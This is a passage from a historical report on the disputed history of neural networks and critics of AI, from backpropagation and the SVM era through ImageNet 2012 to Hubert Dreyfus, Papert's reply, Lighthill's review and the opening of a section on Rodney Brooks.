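The method has no counterpart to the perceptron convergence theorem. Gradient descent goes downhill from wherever it starts, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Critics of neural networks relied on this objection for the next twenty years.

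### Many discoverers and one audience

Rosenblatt's 1962 book contained a "back-propagating error correction procedure", though he had no theory of how well it would work. Control engineers were using similar mathematics by the 1960s, and in 1970 the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method of computing derivatives backward, without neural networks in mind. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed using such a method for networks in the early 1970s. In the mid-1980s David Parker in the United States, LeCun in France, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, working together, arrived at the same idea, apparently independently of the others.

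Werbos's experience is the best evidence that a good idea was blocked because the perceptron controversy had been closed. He told Olazaran that in 1970 or 1971 he showed Minsky his method for training multilayer perceptrons, as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky found it unpromising. His thesis committee then decided that a 20-page paper on the method was too slight for a doctorate, so he applied it to political forecasting in order to graduate. In 1981 he asked Charles Smith, who directed a center at MIT, to support a project on networks. According to Werbos, Smith called the idea workable but said that Werbos, a civil servant, was the wrong person to pursue it. Smith later helped fund Rumelhart's group.

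This is Werbos's account of his own disappointments, but Minsky confirmed part of it. Minsky brought up the meeting without being asked and said he had thought the method too slow and too likely to get stuck. These technical objections were reasonable in 1970. The committee may also have had ordinary academic reasons for wanting more. If Smith rejected a sound proposal because of Werbos's job, that comes closer to suppression.

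The 1986 papers contained working experiments. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network with a single hidden unit to compute XOR, which took 558 passes through the four cases. Training a network to compute the parity of four inputs took 2,825 passes through all sixteen patterns, or 45,200 trials. The three researchers admitted that local minima were possible in principle, but reported that these had rarely caused trouble in practice. They presented the result as an answer to the challenge in Minsky and Papert's book. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 by asking whether 45,200 trials was a good result or a bad one, a fair question that nobody had a theory to answer.

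Many researchers had stopped waiting for one. Rumelhart's group had funding, students and a widely read two-volume book, and its experiments would run on an ordinary personal computer. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg soon trained NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units, to pronounce English text. It reached 95 percent accuracy on the 1,024 words it was trained on and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker. A commercial program with handwritten rules still did better, but it had taken years to develop, while NETtalk had taken a summer. Olazaran cites a survey of publications which estimated that the neural network community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

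Papert said the 1986 experiments were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s without much funding. Faster computers became essential only later, when the problems were bigger.

### The second decline

At Bell Labs in the late 1980s, LeCun used backpropagation to train convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across an image, using the same weights at every position, so they can detect a stroke wherever it appears, which the simple perceptron could not do. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) describes the networks as a sequence of stages, each built around a bank of such filters.

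The method that displaced neural networks came from the same laboratory. Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed the support vector machine (SVM), which, like a perceptron, separates two classes with a boundary. Where a perceptron stops at the first boundary that works, an SVM finds the one with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap to the nearest example. If the correct answers tᵢ are +1 and −1, it looks for the weights w and the constant b that

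minimize ½|w|² subject to tᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example xᵢ.

This problem has no false minima, so training an SVM again on the same data with the same settings gives the same answer. With a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two examples, an SVM can also have curved boundaries. Vapnik's theory limits the expected error on new examples using the ratio R²/γ², which also limits how many corrections a perceptron needs. Neural networks with hidden layers had no comparable theory.

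In 1995 Vapnik made two bets with Larry Jackel, who headed the department, each for a fancy dinner. Jackel lost his bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks worked as well as they did. Vapnik lost his bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still be using networks like those of 1995.

The clearest practical comparison of the two methods comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In 2003, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, gathered earlier results and added new ones.

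| Method | Distortion of training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | affine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network (1998) | affine | 0.8% |
| Boosted LeNet-4, several such networks combined (1998) | affine | 0.7% |
| Virtual SVM | affine | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network (2003) | affine | 0.6% |
| Fully connected network (2003) | elastic | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network (2003) | elastic | 0.4% |

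Affine distortions shift, stretch, rotate or slant a digit. Elastic distortions also make its strokes wobble, as an unsteady hand would. Both produce extra training images whose correct labels are already known. A virtual SVM is an SVM retrained on altered copies of the examples that determined its decision boundary.

The best neural network had the lowest error rate, 0.4 percent, a record at the time. But it was trained with elastic distortions, which no SVM in the table used. With affine distortions, the best network and the best SVM tied at 0.6 percent. The gap between LeNet-5 and the virtual SVM is only about 20 digits out of 10,000, which could easily be luck. So a reviewer around 2000 could honestly say that networks were no more accurate than their rivals and much harder to analyze. But these figures gave no reason to think that research on networks was finished.

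The SVM's guarantees were also less useful than they sounded. The limits on error were usually too loose for an engineer to know what error to expect, and someone still had to choose the kernel. In 2017, after the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a prize lecture, LeCun objected to the preference for theory in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and he blamed the opposite attitude for leading the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years.

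Researchers also rejected neural networks for more mundane reasons. Simard and colleagues wrote that people thought training a network took "arcane black magic", and that engineers avoided convolutional networks because they were complicated to program. By contrast, a graduate student could download and use an SVM in an afternoon.

Citation counts can miss this second decline. The ratio charted in *Neurons spike back* depends on the search terms that Cardon and colleagues used to collect connectionist and symbolic papers. The connectionist list includes "perceptron" and "deep learning", and the symbolic list includes "expert system", "Lisp" and "minimax". Neither includes "support vector machine", so the ratio could have moved in favor of networks while they were losing to SVMs. A second analysis mapped the 100 authors cited most in papers mentioning artificial intelligence and linked those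 who often appeared in the same reference lists. A clustering program divided them into two groups. This is good evidence that AI had separate literatures, but these can form without anyone being excluded.

### What peer review can show

Neural Information Processing Systems, then known as NIPS, was the leading conference for this kind of research. According to Simard and colleagues, its organizers pointed out in 2000 that the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Mentioning SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods (the last two are kinds of probabilistic modeling) in the title was positively correlated with acceptance.

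This remark does not prove prejudice, though people often cite it as proof. It is a second-hand report made three years later, without figures. The organizers did have the data and no obvious reason to invent the result, so network papers probably were doing worse. But if the most ambitious students had already moved to SVMs, the remaining papers could have been weaker on average. To test for prejudice, someone would have had to send reviewers the same paper under different titles.

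In 2012 LeCun wrote to the chairs of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) to withdraw a paper after reading its reviews, and the letter soon circulated online. He wrote that the paper's system beat all published results on three standard datasets and ran much faster than competing methods. The system also learned all its features from data, and he was astonished that the reviewers had counted this against it. The letter mentions two of the paper's ideas, "purity trees" and "optimal covers". Farabet, Couprie, LeCun and colleagues presented what must be the same work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) a few months later, under the title *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*.

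That acceptance shows that competent reviewers elsewhere thought the paper good enough to publish, and that by 2012 the resistance was confined to computer vision. Even in that field LeCun was hardly an outsider, since he had been a program chair of CVPR in 2006. The letter's main weakness as evidence is that its description of the reviews comes from an angry author.

The reviewers had a reasonable objection that the letter leaves out. Since the late 1950s, according to LeCun's *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning* (2013), people had designed the features used in pattern recognition, such as edges or textures, and the machine had learned only how to classify them. Vision researchers had spent their careers finding out which features mattered. A system that learned everything from pixels might score well but teach them little about vision. Some neural network researchers later admitted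 a similar problem. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) warned that without knowing how such networks work, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. It proposed tests such as covering part of an image to see whether the network's answer changed.

In his 2019 Turing Award lecture, Hinton also said that NIPS had turned down a paper on deep learning because it had already accepted one, and that a reviewer had told Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal that neural network papers had no place at ICML. If these stories are accurate, they are better evidence of suppression than the correlation is, because the stated reasons concerned the type of research, not the quality of the papers. But Hinton told them years later to an appreciative audience, after neural networks had succeeded, and he didn't produce the reviews.

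Single rejections are weak evidence because conference reviewing is inconsistent. In 2014 NIPS gave about 170 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and each would have rejected around half of the papers that the other accepted. Researchers in any field who submit papers for twenty years will get some absurd rejections.

The bad reputation of neural networks may have done more damage than reviewers did. In an interview in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, a computer vision researcher recalled starting a doctorate as an earlier wave of interest in neural networks was fading, and being told that they did not work and should be left alone. The researcher followed this advice, learned very little about them, and so had no paper on them for reviewers to reject.

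### A few safe places

The people who kept working on neural networks still had jobs in universities and industry. Hinton was a professor in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and, from 2003, LeCun in New York. Simard, who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, was at Microsoft. Banks had no reason to care whether a method was fashionable if it read the amount on a check correctly, and in the early 2000s systems based on LeCun's networks were processing between 10 and 20 percent of all American checks.

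The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-running collaborations between scientists at different universities, helped bring Hinton to Canada in 1987. In 2004 it started a program on neural computation and perception under his direction, and LeCun and Bengio joined. The program's budget was small for the field, and CIFAR spent much of it on bringing researchers together. According to the participants, NIPS declined to host a workshop on deep learning in 2007, so they used CIFAR money to hold their own meeting alongside the conference.

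The program's early success was a 2006 method from Hinton's group that trained a deep network one layer at a time on unlabeled data, then adjusted the whole network with backpropagation. It convinced many people that networks with many layers could be trained. Researchers later found that they could usually skip the layer-by-layer stage if they had enough labeled examples and fast enough computers. So CIFAR kept together a community whose general belief was right, even though its main technical idea at the time proved mostly unnecessary.

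Other groups worked without CIFAR's support. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had worked on neural networks throughout, and in 2010 its members trained an ordinary network on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games. The network misclassified only 0.35 percent of the MNIST test digits. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* cites the result as a sign that better use of hardware had mattered more than better algorithms. That seems right, since training with backpropagation on distorted images was an old method.

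### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest for programs that classify pictures. Each program learned from about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses at the category of each new picture. The winning program got all five guesses wrong for 28.2 percent of pictures in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Both winners used features that people had designed.

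In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition with a combination of convolutional networks that had an error rate of 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which again relied on hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2 percent. Some of the winning networks had trained on additional ImageNet pictures, but without those networks the error rate was still 16.4 percent. A single network had eight layers with about 60 million learned weights and took five or six days to train on two GPUs.

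The result settled within weeks a question that conference papers had left open for years. Every entrant had the same training pictures, the organizers kept the test answers secret, and a method could win without a committee finding it interesting. The margin was also far larger than anyone could have shown on handwritten digits, where the best methods were within a few dozen mistakes of one another.

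Neural networks probably could not have won many years sooner, even if reviewers had been kinder. The ImageNet collection did not exist before 2009. Simard and colleagues estimated in 2003 that computers had become about 30 times faster in eight years. At that rate, a training run that took five or six days in 2012 would have taken about nine months in 2003, not counting the extra gain from GPUs. A better-funded community might have collected a large dataset or tried GPUs earlier, but its machines would still have been much slower.

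The second decline of neural networks is a weaker case of suppression, as this report defines it, than the affected researchers' accounts suggest. Neural network researchers kept their posts and much of their ability to publish, and their rivals had good results. The neural network researchers did lose students and places at conferences, and some of that loss probably went beyond what the evidence justified, because nearly equal error rates were no reason to tell students to avoid the field.

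The defenders of neural networks were strongly vindicated. Their central claim, that networks could learn better features than people could design, proved correct, for roughly the reasons they had given. The winning network also built directly on their work. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were Hinton's students, and their network was similar to LeCun's but larger.

### The positions reverse

In 2012 LeCun and Bengio founded their own conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It was informally known as "the deep learning conference", according to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016). Within a few years neural networks dominated the older conferences as well.

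Symbolic researchers may now be in the position that connectionists were in around 2000. *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review* (Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière, 2019) used the words in 12,364 manuscripts, mostly from 2007 to 2017, to predict whether conferences had accepted them. Words such as "neural", "gradient" and "train" were associated with acceptance, while "logic", "rule" and "knowledge" were associated with rejection.

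The data are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Most labels came from checking whether an online preprint later appeared at a major conference. Preprints that did not were labeled as probably rejected, so a logic paper that went to a specialist journal instead could count as a rejection. The only manuscripts in the prediction test with known outcomes were 427 submissions to ICLR, and on these the model did no better than chance from titles or abstracts. This is partly because the sample was small and perhaps also because papers at a deep learning conference use similar words.

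Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière also point out that reviewers who valued high benchmark scores would have produced the same pattern without any prejudice against symbolic methods. The same caution applies to the remark about NIPS in 2000. Anyone who takes the earlier correlation as evidence that connectionists were suppressed should draw the same conclusion about symbolic researchers from the later one, which, unlike the earlier one, comes with published data.

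### Whose victory it was

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on deep learning. That award and Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize encouraged the story that a few believers kept neural network research going. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, objects that this story leaves out many of the people who did the work.

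He credits Shun'ichi Amari with using gradient descent to train multilayer networks in 1967, and says that an implementation by Amari's student Saito learned internal representations. He credits Kunihiko Fukushima with an important type of unit in 1969 and with the architecture of the convolutional network in 1979. The earlier critique adds Oh and Jung, who ran neural networks on GPUs in 2004, and Weng, who in 1992 introduced max-pooling, which became a standard way of summarizing neighboring signals.

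Schmidhuber is an interested party, since his own laboratory is among those he thinks have received too little credit. Priority is also a poor measure of influence. Werbos had backpropagation before Rumelhart, who said he had never heard of Werbos. But the dates are easy to check, and they change the history regardless of who deserves a prize. If Amari and Saito could train hidden units in 1967, the problem that the groups at Stanford and SRI had failed to solve was solvable with the mathematics and computers of the time. Amari and Fukushima were working in Japan, where ARPA did not control the budgets, and Fukushima's employer was a broadcasting company.

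## An outside critic: what Hubert Dreyfus got right and wrong

Unlike Rosenblatt, Hinton and LeCun, who had built machines and belonged to the field that turned against their work, Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at MIT who did not program. From 1965 he argued that symbolic AI had misunderstood intelligence and was already stalling. People often list him among the dissenters who proved right, and in 2007 he said that he had won and that his opponents had given up. He was right about much of symbolic AI's trouble, but he also made claims about what digital computers in general could not do, and computers have since done most of it.

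### The case against the forecasts

Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. A talk at RAND in August 1964 grew into the paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), which compared AI researchers to alchemists. The alchemists got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt, then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

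Dreyfus began with AI researchers' own forecasts. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Three years later, a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program Simon had written with Newell and Shaw. There had been little progress towards an important new theorem either. A leading researcher had praised a geometry program for finding a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but Dreyfus traced the proof, which compares the triangle with its mirror image, to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

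Slow progress alone did not show that the approach was wrong, since the problems might just have been hard, so Dreyfus looked at how people solve the same problems. One chess player, thinking aloud for Newell and Simon, said he noticed that an enemy rook had no defender, and only then began to work through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus concluded that the player's awareness of the whole board, at the edge of his attention, had made one part of it look promising, because he could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus called this "zeroing in", and he called working through the moves "counting out". Programs could only count out, and the number of lines they had to examine grew exponentially with each move ahead.

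### Four assumptions

The 1965 paper attacked the assumption that all thinking breaks down into simple, separate operations. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) divided it into four assumptions, which he said were hypotheses that AI researchers treated as axioms.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on/off switches. By 1972 this was easy to criticize. Neurons do fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but physiologists had evidence that the rate of firing carries information and that a neuron adds up its incoming signals in a graded way. Dreyfus also pointed out that the assumption would not help symbolic AI even if it were true. The brain might be a different kind of digital machine, such as a very large perceptron. A computer could simulate that, but the simulation would contain none of the rules of thumb Simon and Minsky were looking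 for.

The psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules when it handles information, whatever the brain is made of. Dreyfus objected that if applying a rule always takes another rule, nobody can ever start. A defender can say that the lowest rules apply automatically, as they do in a computer's circuits. Dreyfus replied that if some orderly behavior needs no instructions, perhaps skilled behavior needs none at any level. His argument shows only that the assumption could be false.

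Dreyfus had better evidence from Newell and Simon's experiments. They compared what people said while solving logic problems with the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program that works by reducing the difference between its current state and its goal. In one case the program's steps matched a person's with five exceptions. At one point the person realized that a rule should have been applied to only one side of an expression and went back to fix the mistake, but nothing in the program corresponded to this correction. Newell and Simon still concluded that a complex but determinate set of laws could explain such behavior. Dreyfus said this was as if Galileo had announced a law for all falling bodies except five. The comparison is a little unfair, because a first model of human thought can be useful without being complete, but the experiment did not support so general a conclusion.

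The weaker, epistemological assumption is that even if people don't follow rules, someone can state rules for whatever they do, and a computer can use those rules to do the same. In Dreyfus's example of riding a bicycle, a physicist can describe the rider's path as a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The formula describes what a good rider achieves but doesn't tell anyone how to ride. He thought language was similar. Linguists had written precise rules for which sentences are grammatical, but people also understand sentences that break the rules. In a conversation about promising authors, "The idea is in the pen" makes sense. Dreyfus thought a machine with rules about which objects fit into which kinds of pen could only reject the sentence or guess.

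He later called this kind of skill "knowing how", as opposed to "knowing that" something is the case. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and Stuart argued that experts have mostly stopped using the rules they learned as beginners and respond directly to the situation.

Dreyfus's most important argument is against the ontological assumption, which holds that the world consists of independent facts that a programmer can enter one at a time. What a knife means depends on whether it is in a kitchen, an operating room or a fight. A program therefore needs to recognize the context, but it can do so only from other facts, whose meaning depends on a wider context. A programmer can stop this regress by listing what usually matters, but almost anything might matter. A bettor can normally judge a horse by its age, jockey and past results, but it might also matter that the jockey has quarreled with the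 owner or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. There are too many such possibilities for a program to check them all.

Dreyfus believed that people avoid this problem because they are always in a situation. They have bodies and needs, which make some things stand out and leave the rest in the background. He also noticed that the robot builders at SRI found it cheaper to let a robot look at the world than to store a detailed model of it, an idea that later roboticists took much further.

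Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but thought this might be impossible in practice. He cited Hans Bremermann's estimate that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. This limit is much too high to support his doubt. A human brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms, so a classical simulation that updated each atom 10¹⁵ times a second, using a thousand bits each time, would need 10⁴⁴ bits per second. That is less than a thousandth of the limit for a single gram.

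### Four kinds of intelligent behavior

Dreyfus divided intelligent behavior into four areas and used these arguments to forecast how far a digital computer could go in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memorizing nonsense syllables, looking up words one by one | Programmable | Computers already did it |
| II. Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, logic with a mechanical proof procedure | Programmable | Computers already did it |
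| III. Complex formal | Chess, Go, theorems with no mechanical proof procedure | Programmable in principle, only partly in practice | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a top Go player in 2016 |
| IV. Nonformal | Riddles, translation, recognizing varied and distorted patterns | Not programmable | Neural networks became good at all of these, mostly after 2012 |

Dreyfus cared most about the boundary between formal and nonformal behavior. Chess has exact rules, so a computer could in principle calculate everything, but this would take far too long. Programmers therefore borrowed human shortcuts, such as judging a position's strength, and Dreyfus thought these shortcuts depended on nonformal abilities that a computer could not have.

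### Papert's reply

Papert, Minsky's coauthor on *Perceptrons*, answered the 1965 paper and two later articles in a long and often insulting memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). But the memo also makes several objections that are still good.

He called the most common mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot imagine it. Dreyfus had written that each word's meaning depends on the other words around it, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied with two equations:

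x + y = 101 and x − y = 99.

Here too, x depends on y and y depends on x, but a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus had found a similar circle in chess, where the danger to one piece depends on the danger to others. Papert pointed out that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition works because it stops at 0.

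Papert also accused Dreyfus of comparing computers with people who do not exist. A betting program that ignores the horse's allergy will sometimes lose to a well-informed human, but so will most people.

Another objection was that Dreyfus never asked how much computing a task needed. He had put checkers among the games that computers could master and chess among those they could not, partly because he believed a program could explore every possibility in checkers up to twenty moves ahead. Papert thought seven was a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a checkers position. Looking twenty moves ahead would then mean examining 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, lines of play. A computer that examined a million lines a second would take about 2,500 years to choose one move. Checkers programs won without exploring every possibility, and the two games differed only in degree. Dreyfus seems to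 have accepted this, because by 1972 he had moved checkers into the same category as chess.

If the difference was one of degree, a bigger machine might overcome it. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all possible computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, even though a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. This is the strongest point in the memo, and the next fifty years bore it out.

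Papert's reply to Dreyfus's claim that AI had stagnated was less convincing. He said Dreyfus relied on an anthology from 1963 and mistook a maturing field for a stalled one. He compared AI to aviation, where the early pioneers built whole airplanes, while later engineers worked on narrow technical problems and made less visible progress. The comparison is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse any field that has stopped producing results. Papert thought intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and operations on it, so AI mainly needed more money and people. He dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organizing machines. Today's neural networks usually start with random weights and organize themselves by learning, so the romantics were closer to the truth than either Papert or Dreyfus.

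### The chess game

In 1967, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

People often say that Dreyfus claimed computers would never play chess and then lost to one. Dreyfus protested that he was describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. His sentence supports him, since it is in the present tense and appears in a survey of existing programs. He also called himself "a rank amateur" at chess.

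But his general argument did imply a prediction. He had written in the same paper that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, and he had used chess as a main example. Papert saw that this put Dreyfus in a difficult position. If MacHack was a significant advance, Dreyfus's theory had failed its first test. If it was not, "near" could mean somewhere beyond the ability of most human players. Dreyfus chose the second answer in 1972, writing that MacHack had stopped improving and had lost all its tournament games in the previous two years, as one should expect of a digital computer.

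### How AI researchers treated him

The hostility is well documented, though Dreyfus preserved much of the evidence. RAND held a meeting in 1966 where computer experts discussed his paper, and it released an edited transcript. Dreyfus quoted participants who called the paper "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". J. C. R. Licklider, then at IBM, tried to defend one of its recommendations, that people and computers should work together. Papert protested against "crediting Dreyfus with any good" and called it unprincipled to agree with him. Simon later said he resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage".

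The best-known story about Dreyfus's treatment is his recollection that his colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen eating lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, remembered eating with him to show the others that they should not treat a person that way. Weizenbaum disagreed strongly with Dreyfus's views, which makes him a good witness, although both men were recalling events from years before.

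This was ostracism, but there is little sign that Dreyfus lost money, publications or posts because of it. Paul Armer, who had hired him at RAND, delayed the paper, then released it after deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to withhold it. The National Science Foundation and RAND both supported work on the 1972 book, and a major commercial publisher published it. Dreyfus thanked Papert, among others, for criticism that had made the book harder to dismiss. He later became a professor at Berkeley.

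Dreyfus's tone explains part of the reception. He accused Simon of misleading the public, and he admitted that the first part of his book sounded accusatory. Other critics said similar things about parts of the field without provoking the same reaction. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation, wrote that high-quality automatic translation was nowhere in sight. AI researchers still invited Bar-Hillel to address their special interest group. In his preface to Dreyfus's book, Oettinger asked the field to correct Dreyfus's mistakes gently instead of "pelting him with acrimonious invective". But Bar-Hillel and Oettinger also had technical reputations, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they were treated better because of their tone or because the field saw them as insiders.

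Dreyfus had no rival research program, which probably affected what researchers did more than how they felt. He advised them to build tools that helped people think and, in the long run, machines that were not digital. But he could not say how to build such machines, so a graduate student convinced by his book in 1972 would have had nothing to work on.

### A critic who moved money

One outside critic of AI, James Lighthill, did change budgets. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, asked him to review the field. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge, best known for his work on fluids, and had never worked in AI.

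The council published Lighthill's report in 1973, along with replies from other scientists. The report divided the field into three parts. Lighthill approved of advanced automation, such as the control of industrial machines, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much more critical of work meant to connect the two, especially efforts to build general-purpose robots. Like Dreyfus, he argued that methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones because the number of possibilities exploded. Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, joined John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory in debating him on television. The council cut its support anyway, and for the next decade only a few British universities had substantial AI groups.

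Lighthill was as much an outsider as Dreyfus, and he had no rival program either. However, the people who controlled the funding had asked for Lighthill's opinion and could spend the money on something else. RAND had commissioned Dreyfus, but ARPA paid for most American AI and had no need to act on what he wrote.

The cuts fell on symbolic AI, so the leading program in a field can also lose support because of an outsider's judgment. Whether this was suppression depends on how well the evidence supported Lighthill. He was right that researchers had promised far too much, and they were able to answer him in published replies. But one man's short review was a weak basis for cutting a whole country's research. In 1973 Michie's group had a robot, Freddy, that could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them, a real advance in the kind of work Lighthill thought least of.

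### Dreyfus's record, claim by claim

Symbolic AI stalled, as Dreyfus predicted, and largely for the reasons he gave. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers found that programs lacked common sense, and that nobody could write down all the background facts or tell a program which ones mattered. Expert systems worked best in narrow domains, where the programmer could decide in advance what was relevant. Dreyfus was also right to doubt Simon's timetable, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted.

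Dreyfus was also right that skill does not consist of rules that an expert could state. Programs became good at recognizing objects and translating by learning from examples, and he had written that people usually learn nonformal skills the same way. This is his best claim to having been right for the right reasons.

Dreyfus's claim about digital computers failed. He had said in 1972 that chess programs needed something like a master's way of seeing the board, and doubted that discrete calculations could provide it. Yet Deep Blue, the chess program that won in 1997, did so mainly by counting out, examining about 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, worked in a way very close to Dreyfus's account of zeroing in followed by counting out. One of its neural networks took the whole board as input and picked out promising moves, and a search then worked through them.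 Dreyfus had described the missing part correctly, but he was wrong to doubt that a digital computer could provide it.

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Dreyfus had grouped theorems that have no mechanical proof procedure with chess, where he expected some progress but thought computers would need human intuition to get far. The proof is strong evidence against this practical forecast. It is less direct evidence against his claim about nonformal behavior, to which ordinary translation is the clearer counterexample.

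Dreyfus does badly if he is judged by whether later successes descended from his work. He influenced some roboticists, but the networks that solved the problems he identified came from Rosenblatt, Rumelhart, Hinton, LeCun and others who did not need his philosophy. If AI's leaders had listened to him in 1965, they might have spent less on symbolic programs, but it is hard to see how they would have reached neural networks any sooner, because he was telling them to look beyond digital machines.

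### What he thought of neural networks

Dreyfus did not include neural networks in his attack on AI. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother described symbolic AI and neural networks as rival schools, the first modeling intelligence on problem solving and the second on learning. They thought the second school had deserved a better chance than it got.

But they doubted it would succeed. A network trained on examples has to generalize to new cases, and there are endless ways to define which cases are similar. To generalize as people do, the brothers argued, a network might need a structure much like the human brain's, and perhaps a human body and human needs. Dreyfus died in 2017, shortly before the first large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, mostly to predict the next word.

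### Do language models refute him?

Philosophers were still arguing in 2025 and 2026 about whether language models refute Dreyfus. Those who think so point out that he said a machine able to use natural language "would have to have a body". Language models have no body, run on digital computers and break text into discrete pieces, yet they can explain what "The idea is in the pen" means in a conversation about authors. Dreyfus's defenders may answer that the models do not really understand the sentence. But in 1972 he wrote that Turing's test, which asks only whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's, was just what critics needed to judge AI, and by that standard he has lost.

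On the opposite reading, Dreyfus has been proved right. He attacked the belief that intelligence consists of explicit rules applied to independent facts, and AI became good at language only after engineers gave up that belief. Nobody wrote the rules that a language model uses. It adjusts its representation of each word according to the surrounding words, rather than storing fixed meanings and then fitting them to a context, so it largely avoids the regress that defeated symbolic programs. Dreyfus also limited his argument to attempts to program adult intelligence directly. He wrote that whether a computer could start like a child and learn was a further question.

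Much of the disagreement is about what it means to formalize something. A language model is a very long list of arithmetic operations, so in one sense it is a set of formal rules that reproduces skilled behavior, and the epistemological assumption was that such rules were possible. Dreyfus had partly anticipated this objection. He accepted that a computer could reproduce behavior by calculating the physics of a brain, but denied that this would formalize what the person knew. He had no category for a neural network that works directly on language with rules that no one could have written down. Such a network does not simulate a brain's physics, and its arithmetic does not consist of statements about pens and authors.

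Dreyfus's claim about bodies is harder to defend. He said that the machine itself needed a body. Some of his defenders say instead that language models get their sense of what matters from the people who wrote their training text, who had bodies and needs. That may well be true, but it is a different claim. It would be easier to test if a network could learn the same skill without human examples. In 2017 a program called AlphaZero did this for chess and Go. It was given only the rules and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, so its skill did not come from human players. Nobody can run the same experiment on ordinary language, because a machine trained without human speech or writing would have no human language to learn.

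## Dissent inside the leading laboratory: Brooks, Agre and embodied AI

Rodney Brooks gave AI researchers robots to build, which Dreyfus had not done when he argued that intelligence depends on having a body. Brooks joined the faculty of MIT in 1984, whose AI laboratory Minsky and Papert had once directed, and began to argue that a robot could do without the central model of the world that symbolic AI prioritized. He worked at one of the laboratories that had received most of ARPA's money, although people often list him with Rosenblatt as a suppressed dissenter. His career therefore also shows what can happen to a dissenter who has a good post and a budget.

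### A robot in three layers

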